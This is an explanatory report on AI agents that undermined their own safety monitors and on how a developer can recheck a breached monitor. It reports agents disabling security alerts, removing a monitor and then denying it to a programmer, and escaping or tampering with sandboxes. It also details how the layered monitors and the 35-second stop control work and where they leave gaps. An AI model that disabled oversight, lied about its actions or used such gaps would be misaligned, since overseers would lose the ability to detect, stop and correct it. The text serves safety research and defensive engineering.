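In the earlier cases, agents mostly escaped from places that monitors didn't cover or that sandboxes should have closed off. Two cases in the first week of October involved the monitoring itself. On 3 October, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent repairing a testing system had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. It switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. On 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't.

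The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents started software with monitoring turned off. OpenAI said it didn't "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior" and was still trying to find out whether the agents had followed their instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to avoid monitoring.

The first explanation fits the 3 October case quite well, since an alert is a message and the agent's instructions forbade messages. It fits the second case less well, because overeager copying might explain the missing monitor but not the denial. Still, OpenAI didn't need to settle the question before deciding what to do with the reports. Both agents had influenced their own monitoring, so a lack of alerts after that point was no evidence that they had behaved well.

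On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

Agents could have used this gap, but that is not evidence that they did. Repairing it was a graded response, and if the repair works, it is probably enough to justify trusting the monitor's future reports. The monitor's earlier all-clears, however, deserve trust only where separate evidence, such as network logs out of the agents' reach, shows that nothing was missing.

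### How OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring

On 29 October OpenAI described a four-layer monitoring system, which NDTV Profit reported in detail. The first layer consists of probes, the small detectors that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face incident. They are set to miss less, which produces many false alarms. In the second layer, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent in the third layer reconstructs what happened. For the most sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the agent's record with network logs and other outside evidence.

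OpenAI has two ways to catch more of the harmful activity that its probes, an early layer of oversight, miss. Activity from its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its internal coding agents skips the probes and goes straight to the AI reviewer. For other work, the system sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes have cleared.

The random check catches few harmful events, but it helps staff estimate how many the probes miss. Suppose the probes clear a million pieces of activity, 200 of them harmful. The reviewer sees one in 20 of these, or about 50,000, including about 10 harmful ones, and catches eight. Staff can multiply eight by 20 and estimate that the probes missed 160. The estimate is too low because the reviewer missed two, but it is much better than none. An agent also can't arrange for its worst actions to fall outside the sample, because the selection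 is random.

The outside evidence in the fourth layer matters even more for independence. An agent can leave its plans out of its reasoning, but the network log should still record any server it contacts. In July, however, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, so a log stored there might not have been safe.

OpenAI also keeps the monitor's verdicts out of its training rewards. A flagged example keeps the reward it earned and stays in the training data. This avoids teaching the model to hide what the monitor looks for. But if the model earned the reward by cheating, training still reinforces the cheating. OpenAI has to correct that another way, such as by fixing the task so that the same trick no longer earns a reward.

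High-priority security alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes. Some critical alerts pause the job automatically while people investigate. The version OpenAI has adapted for some customers of its most capable models is weaker. Flagged cases don't routinely go to OpenAI's human reviewers, partly for privacy reasons. Where the product supports it, the system can pause the conversation for the user to review.

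### A stop control that fails closed

OpenAI announced a new stop control on 9 November. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks its research jobs and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. It works somewhat like a hotel key card that the front desk can cancel. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains the steps:

1. A researcher starts a job, and Control Room gives it an identification number.
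2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If a monitor or a member of staff has ended the job, the engine refuses the request.

OpenAI put the control in the inference engine because researchers constantly write and change the code for their own jobs, so a stop button built into each job could easily break. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporarily stored permissions, which let the engines handle requests without checking each one with Control Room. OpenAI hopes to reduce the delay to zero.

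With a control like this on 20 September, OpenAI could have ended the run's output within about 19 minutes of the breach if staff had decided to stop it as soon as they acknowledged the alert. If they had used the full 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, the output would have ended after about 46 minutes. The run actually continued for nearly three hours. Most of the remaining delay would come from noticing the problem and deciding what to do, so cutting the 35 seconds to zero would make little difference in a case like this. It might matter more for a job with many agents, because 1,000 agents each producing 50 tokens a second can write another 1.75 million tokens in those 35 seconds.

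Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engines refuse every request it covers until it works again, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). An agent that crashed Control Room would therefore cut off its own output. When OpenAI announced the system, the fail-closed rule already applied to all its frontier research, and the company was extending it to the rest.

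OpenAI responds quite differently when a monitor raises an alarm:

| What happens | What OpenAI's design does | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| A probe flags some activity | Another model examines it | Graded |
| Staff can't rule out a severe alert in 30 minutes | Staff should pause the activity | Graded, with a fixed limit |
| A monitor raises certain critical alerts | The system pauses the affected job | Categorical for that job |
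| Control Room fails | The engines refuse output to every job it covers | Categorical for all of them |

The difference makes sense. An alarm is evidence about one job, and most alarms are probably false, so stopping all research after each one would be unreasonable. But staff need Control Room to act on the alarms. Without it, even a perfect monitor might only report harm that nobody can stop quickly, as happened in September.

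When Control Room fails closed, the research that depends on it stops. At 99.9% availability, that would mean about nine hours of lost research time a year. A company whose unfinished models have no customers can tolerate this, but staff under pressure may still look for ways to run a job outside the system. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report, says OpenAI continually checks for models running outside it.

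The design has other limits. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that refusing further output doesn't necessarily end a job's other processes. A program that an agent has already started might keep running, and staff may have to stop it separately. Failing closed also wouldn't help if an agent could make Control Room keep approving a job that staff had ended. According to CIOL, OpenAI hasn't published independent performance results or figures on how often it has used the system or how many interventions followed false alarms.

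The October cases suggest another possible gap, between the monitor and the stop control. If an agent removes its monitor, Control Room may still be working correctly and accept the job. One solution would be to require a regular signal from the monitor and refuse output when the signal stops, so that the monitor also fails closed in at least that case.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described an approach with four parts: training models to behave as intended, isolating them in sandboxes, blocking dangerous actions and monitoring what they do. OpenAI calls this "defense in depth", the engineering term for using several layers so that the others can still help when one fails. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the Hugging Face incident had shown that sandboxes alone weren't enough.

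The layers also change as a model moves out of research. During training, OpenAI keeps the model off the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects internet access by the model. Once employees use the model, it may need access to the internet, the company's code and its chat app. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring, so a compromised monitor would do more damage then than in a sealed training run.

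### Does repeated repair hide a deeper fault?

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for withdrawing its long-horizon model and reporting the problem in detail, but objected that it then put a badly misaligned model back into use with better monitoring. He argued that the monitoring mostly caught the model's attempts to get around restrictions and did little to remove its inclination to try. A company that keeps patching the latest symptom, he wrote, is "sitting on a time bomb", because a more capable model will find gaps that nobody has patched yet.

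He also thought OpenAI hadn't explained why its earlier monitoring noticed the problem so late, or how the new system would catch behaviour that nobody had anticipated. If such behaviour is common, he suggested, the right response might be to treat the training run as a failure and start again. Otherwise the developer risks teaching the model to hide its misalignment. He accepted that this standard currently looks unreasonably high.

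Dean Ball, writing on behalf of OpenAI, rejected both "alarmism" and "complacency" and argued for careful measurement, monitoring and transparency. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also said it was changing how it trains its models as well as how it contains them. It is rewarding models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely, and training them to distrust instructions from agents that lack the authority to give them. OpenAI says its priority is to develop general techniques that work against "new and unforeseen forms of misalignment", which at least addresses the charge that it only patches known problems.

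OpenAI's own tests partly support both sides. In a test it built after the incident, models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the cybersecurity evaluation when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Whether agents attack their surroundings therefore depends on the circumstances, and ordinary product safeguards can make such attacks much less likely. But the models still showed the tendency when OpenAI removed those safeguards, as developers often do to find out what a model is capable of.

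The sequence of events is similarly mixed. OpenAI took weeks to recognise the problem behind the Hugging Face incident but only 15 minutes to detect the September one, which also did far less damage. This is progress, but mostly in detection, whereas Mowshowitz's complaint was about the models' behaviour. A new message board appeared on the day OpenAI finished its July repair, which closely fits his prediction. The October cases also fit it closely, because OpenAI had to explain a different kind of failure within a week of resuming training under tighter security.

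Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 tried to get around boundaries about 85% less often than two earlier models, and that every attempt was minor and reported by the model itself. In two harder tests without safeguards, where the model couldn't complete the task without escaping, it tried to escape or tamper with its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, hundreds of thousands of runs would produce thousands of attempts, though most runs aren't designed to provoke them. If these figures hold up, training can make models less likely to attempt this, but developers still need working monitors to catch the attempts that remain.

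Critics also doubt that companies will give safety enough weight when it slows them down. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. But Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had welcomed the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that she argued pacing development means taking as long as necessary to meet reasonable safety standards.

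OpenAI has since given four outside organisations access to its models and internal systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether existing safeguards would detect a model that secretly worked against its developers. This access addresses part of Mowshowitz's objection, because outsiders have less reason than OpenAI to accept a narrow repair as enough. They can also look for failures that OpenAI's own tests weren't designed to find.

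OpenAI's leaders have also proposed shared capability limits that a developer could exceed only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. According to InfoCom, they want the criteria for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI argues that common standards would let a company take more precautions without falling behind its rivals. Anthropic's February change left this competitive problem unsolved.

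## What must be rechecked before a breached monitor is trusted again?

A company that voids a monitor's reports also needs a rule for when to trust new ones. Without one, the agent may stay idle long after the monitor is repaired, or staff may gradually start relying on the all-clears again after a few weeks without incident, even though nobody has checked the monitor. A safety case can supply the rule because it records which evidence supports which claim, and therefore which claims must be rechecked after a breach.

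### How a breach affects a safety case

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a method for building safety cases that relies on searching for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the support for it. People who use the method also write counter-cases that argue for the opposite conclusion, and they record how they answered each doubt. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

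*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater. The wrong setting in the running example could produce all of them:

- An *undermining* defeater makes the evidence unreliable. The 400 all-clears came from a record that the agent could edit.
- An *undercutting* defeater breaks the step from the evidence to the claim. The monitor really did miss only 10% of harmful events in last spring's tests, but the agent couldn't edit those records, so the result doesn't show what the monitor missed last week.
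- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. The company would have one if it found that the agent had deleted an entry and the monitor had then passed the batch.

The company has the first two as soon as it discovers the setting. They leave the claim about the monitor unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, but they don't show that any of these claims is false.

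*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through a similar doubt about a claim that incident monitoring detects all new kinds of cyber attack within a day. The developer can rebut the doubt, mitigate it or accept it as residual. The company could rebut its own doubt by finding a protected copy of the record that shows no edits, or mitigate it by having people read the week's work.

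Accepting a residual doubt is much easier, and therefore easier to abuse. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that Bloomfield and Rushby ignore an accepted doubt when they weigh the evidence and set no threshold for how much evidence is enough. A manager could accept the breach as a residual doubt and have the same safety case on paper as before it. Someone who doesn't need the agent's work should decide whether to accept the doubt.

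In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. On a natural reading, this applies to a run that has already started, so a breach that reopens a claim should delay the run until someone has dealt with it. OpenAI calls full safety cases a "north star" that it is still working towards. Its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not deployed models, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, so they wouldn't apply to the software company's agent.

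### Tracing the damage

Suppose the company's safety case rests on alignment tests, the monitor and a sandbox. The tests suggest that 1% of the agent's batches are harmful, or four of the 400 it completes each week. The monitor misses 10% of those, and the sandbox contains 90% of what the monitor misses. That leaves 0.04 harmful batches a week with effects outside the sandbox, or about two a year. The company has decided it can accept that rate.

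| Claim | Evidence | After the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of batches are harmful | Alignment tests on a separate machine | Survives |
| | Few alarms since the agent started work | Last week's share falls |
| The monitor catches 90% of harmful batches | Staged events last spring | Reopens |
| The sandbox contains 90% of the rest | Break-out tests by an outside team | Partly reopens |
| | No escapes reported by the monitor | Last week's share falls |

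If the company assumes the monitor catches nothing, the expected number of harmful batches that get out rises from two a year to about 21. That is more risk than managers accepted, though they may be tempted to say that the sandbox was always enough by itself.

Even that figure depends on the sandbox claim still being true, and the breach is evidence against it, because the agent could write to a file it was never supposed to reach. The outside team's tests may still be right about the network, but an engineer who has found one wrong setting has good reason to check the others. Until the other settings are checked, the company can't rule out that the sandbox stops nothing, in which case four harmful batches would get out each week.

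The breach undermines the alignment tests least, because the company ran them beforehand and somewhere the agent couldn't interfere. They would need rechecking too if the same monitor had graded them from records the agent could edit. Evidence that the agent had tampered with the record would also count directly against the claim that it rarely does harm.

The table also shows that the company had used the monitor's reports to support two other claims, about how often the agent does harm and how well the sandbox works. A company that records in advance which claims rely on the monitor can reopen only those claims. That saves a lot of work, since reviewing one published argument, DeepMind's safety case, took six people about a day a week each for three months.

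### Halting, fixing the cause and dating the breach

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used a method from aviation and other safety-critical industries to derive requirements for recovery. They modelled a generic AI developer that uses a coding agent internally, and listed eight hazardous states it could enter. For each state, they wrote one requirement to prevent it, one to get out of it, and one to recover if it has caused losses.

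In one of the eight states, the overseen system has influenced the tools, criteria or data that people use to judge it. To leave this state, the developer must quarantine the affected material until it can replace it from independent sources. If there have been losses, the developer must also find every safety assessment that used the material, invalidate the conclusions, repeat the assessments independently and correct any decisions that relied on the original ones.

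Two other hazards are safeguards too weak for the model and an agent that acts faster than its overseers can respond. If either has caused losses, the developer must halt the agent and audit everything it did during the period. Before restarting the agent, the developer must validate the safeguards if they were too weak, or redesign the system to prevent the delay if the overseers couldn't keep up.

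The strictest requirements therefore apply only after losses. A company whose monitor has lost its independence may not know whether losses occurred, because it relied on the monitor to detect them. It should halt the agent and do the audit first. The requirements come from reasoning about a model built from public documents. They make a sensible checklist, but nobody has shown how well they work in practice.

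Correcting the setting is not enough to fix the cause. In the Cincinnati laboratory incident, the first clean-up added a "zero tolerance" policy on system changes to the agent's configuration, which the agent acknowledged. But it had also acknowledged the original instruction not to install the software, about six hours before installing it. Cuadros and Maiga concluded that software should enforce such refusals. The software company should similarly have someone try to edit the record from the agent's own account and confirm that the attempt fails.

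Some of the agent's access may also outlast the repair. Carlucci and colleagues list stored credentials that still work after permissions change, and background processes that keep running after the agent that started them is stopped. The company should replace any passwords the agent could have read and rebuild the machines it used.

The company then has to establish when the breach began. The engineer believes the setting was wrong for a week, but the start date has to come from a record the agent couldn't edit, such as a change history on another server. If no such record exists, the company has to count the breach from the last time someone independently checked the setting. If that was six weeks ago, it has about 2,400 all-clears to void. KPMG faced a similar question when it chose which years' audit reports to withdraw.

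The effects of a breach can continue after it ends, because coding agents write tests and documentation that developers use to judge later work. If an agent wrote a faulty test during the breach, that test may keep passing code with the same fault for months, even once the monitor is sound.

### Reviewing what people decided

The audit has to cover people's decisions as well as the agent's actions. Carlucci and colleagues require the developer to identify decisions that people made using compromised information, reassess them against the original data, and reverse any they wouldn't have made with full information. Suppose a manager gave the agent access to a second customer database because the breached monitor had shown a quiet week. That decision needs to be reassessed even if the agent did nothing wrong.

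The evidence for the review must come from somewhere the overseen system couldn't reach. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, where no one can change a file after it is saved. This only helps if the developer sets it up before a breach. Otherwise the developer has to reconstruct what happened from network logs, backups and other companies' records.

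An independent reviewer can still look in too few places. In Cincinnati, the overseeing agent checked the installed packages but not the tool registry or the files on disk, so it missed the increase in tool directories from 17 to 124. Cuadros and Maiga warn that the system could have loaded the leftover tools. Comparing the directories or the registry with a copy saved before the incident would have exposed the problem immediately. They recommend including this comparison in every post-incident review.

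Comparing files can reveal unexpected changes, but someone still has to judge the work the agent was supposed to do. If four of the 400 cleared batches are harmful, and reviewers recognise harm when they see it, reading a random 100 gives them a 69% chance of finding at least one harmful batch but only about a 0.4% chance of finding all four. A sample can therefore show that something went wrong, but the company has to read everything to know which work to undo. If it can't read everything, it should start with the batches that could do the most damage.

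### Testing the monitor again

Before the company relies on new all-clears, it should test the monitor on batches whose contents it already knows. It can't safely reuse last spring's test cases if the agent could have read them during the breach. Carlucci and colleagues' quarantine requirement would cover those test cases too, so people should write new ones without the agent's help.

New cases may be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes the results difficult to compare. The company can solve this by running a protected pre-breach copy of the monitor on the new cases. Suppose the current monitor misses 40 of 200 harmful batches, but at its old miss rate it would have missed about 20. If the protected copy also misses about 40, the new cases are probably harder. If the copy misses 20, something has changed the monitor.

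Some of the new cases should include attempts to edit the record, because that is how the monitor lost its independence. The company also needs to test the stop control, because an automatic stop can fail even when the alarm works, as happened at OpenAI in September. Carlucci and colleagues say that a developer that loses the ability to shut an agent down or reverse its changes must restore that ability before the agent takes any more safety-relevant actions.

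### Returning authority in stages

A good test result doesn't justify giving the agent all its old permissions at once. The company could first let it work on an isolated copy of the code while people read every batch. It could then move the agent to the real code, with a person approving each change, and only later let it into customer accounts. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. After its summer pause, OpenAI used smaller training runs to check its safeguards while its largest run stayed on hold.

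Each stage should produce evidence for the next, but an uneventful month produces little. If the agent does 100 batches a week in the first stage, the company should expect about four harmful ones in four weeks. A monitor that now missed 30% of harmful batches would still have a 24% chance of catching all four. The company therefore needs to mix staged harmful batches into the real work and decide beforehand how many misses would send the agent back a stage.

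Someone also needs the authority to return the agent to an earlier stage. The public documents that Carlucci and colleagues studied named an official who could allow temporary use of a model before a full audit, but they named no person or team who could pause or restrict its use. The researchers note that developers may have assigned this job internally without publishing it. If a company names only the person who can approve the next stage, it makes the agent's permissions easier to expand than to reduce.

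The renewed trust should also expire if the company replaces the agent. The company would then have to repeat at least the tests that depend on the agent's behaviour, including any in which the agent tries to get around the monitor.

### When only another AI can do the review

Rechecking is hardest when people can't review the period themselves. Carlucci and colleagues report that people reviewed roughly thirty summaries a week from one AI developer's monitoring. At that rate, 400 batches would take 13 weeks, and a large developer's agents may produce far more work, some of it too difficult for most people to judge. The only practical reviewer may be another AI model, which might have the same blind spots as the monitor or have learned from the same transcripts.

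Herbalife could hire another accounting firm to repeat KPMG's work. An AI developer can similarly use another company's model, but even models from different companies make correlated errors. Suppose four of the 400 batches are harmful, and there is a 30% chance that the reviewing model shares the fault and misses all four. Otherwise it misses 10% of them. On average it will miss about 1.5 harmful batches instead of four. Adding more reviewers with the same possible fault cannot bring that average below 1.2, which is 30% of four.

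The company can hide staged harmful batches among the 400 to see whether the reviewer catches them. This would expose a reviewer that misses familiar kinds of harm, but people can't stage harms they don't know how to recognise. Even ordinary investigations are largely untested. Carlucci and colleagues quote Anthropic admitting that it hadn't evaluated how well its own follow-up investigations catch the behaviour of misaligned models.

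It helps to give the AI reviewer less to decide. Simple programs can compare files with a backup, or check the agent's record against the network log, and they don't share a language model's blind spots. People can then read a random sample of the batches the reviewer cleared, along with the ones that could do the most damage.

The company may also be able to avoid the review by discarding the work. It could restore the code from a protected backup made before the breach and redo the week's tasks under a sound monitor. The company loses a week of work this way, but nobody has to decide whether the old code was safe. Similarly, a model in training could be restarted from a version saved before the breach. Discarding the work can't bring back any customer data the agent sent elsewhere, so the company would still have to check the network logs.

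If the company can neither redo the work nor find a reviewer it has reason to trust, it still doesn't know whether the week was safe. It can use the repaired monitor for new work, but it shouldn't count that week in the agent's safety record or give the agent any permission that depends on the week having been safe.
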